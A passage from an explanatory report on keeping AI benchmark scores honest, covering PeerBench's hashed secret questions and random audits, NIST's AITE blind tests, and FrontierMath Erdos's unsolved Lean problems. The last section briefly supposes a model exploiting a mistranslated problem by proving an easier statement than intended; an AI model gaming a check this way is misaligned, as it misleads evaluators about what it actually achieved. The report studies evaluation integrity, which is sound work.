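4. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions, which the validator must reveal. Other validators check them against the hashes and rerun them.
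5. At the end of the round, validators publish everything and never use those questions for scoring again.

The random check can expose false reporting early. Suppose a validator has misreported a model's answers to five of 100 questions, and the check draws 20 of the 100. It has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. Once the validator has published all 100, other people can check the rest.

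A hash proves that the questions didn't change, but not that they stayed secret. A dishonest validator could show them to a friendly developer before the round. Wohnig and colleagues hope to detect this by comparing scores from different validators, but admit that their protection against training on the questions assumes honest validators. They also want models to run in a sealed environment, but their prototype design lets developers provide access to models through their own services, so a developer could see the questions during the round. However, only models released before validators wrote the questions are eligible.

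PeerBench would also need a constant supply of good questions. Barber and Denain found prices of $200 to $2,000 per practice task, and at those prices 100 new items a month would cost $20,000 to $200,000. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare. If one model scores 70 in March and another scores 74 in April, the April questions may have been easier. Wohnig and colleagues plan to adjust for this but leave the scoring system to future work. They present PeerBench as an addition to public benchmarks, which would remain available for practice and debugging.

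### NIST's blind tests

In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme of blind tests called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Organisations can supply private datasets with a task to perform on them, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party and doesn't release the data.

NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the site posts results for all submitted systems, with the names of the organisations that submitted them. If NIST keeps to this, a developer won't be able to test many versions there and reveal only the best, as it can on Arena. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

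The programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model.

| Test | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 |

None of these tests covers coding or general reasoning, which companies usually advertise. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting models to perform similarly on new data or tasks, and state that NIST doesn't endorse any product. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks and to include leading commercial models. For now, AITE can do little to confirm the scores companies announce when they launch a product.

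### Tests with no answers to leak

A few benchmarks can publish all their questions because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 unsolved mathematics problems. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Developers can study the problems for as long as they like, but they have no solutions to memorise. If a developer trains a model specifically to solve these problems and it proves one, the proof is still a real mathematical result.

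The problem statements still have to be right. Fifty of them came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI had AI translate the other 18 into Lean. Epoch AI warns that the translations may contain errors, and a model could exploit an error by proving a statement easier than the intended problem. Each problem also stops being a useful test once someone publishes a proof. This method works only where a computer can check an answer that nobody has found yet, which rules out most of the office work, writing and advice people use AI for.
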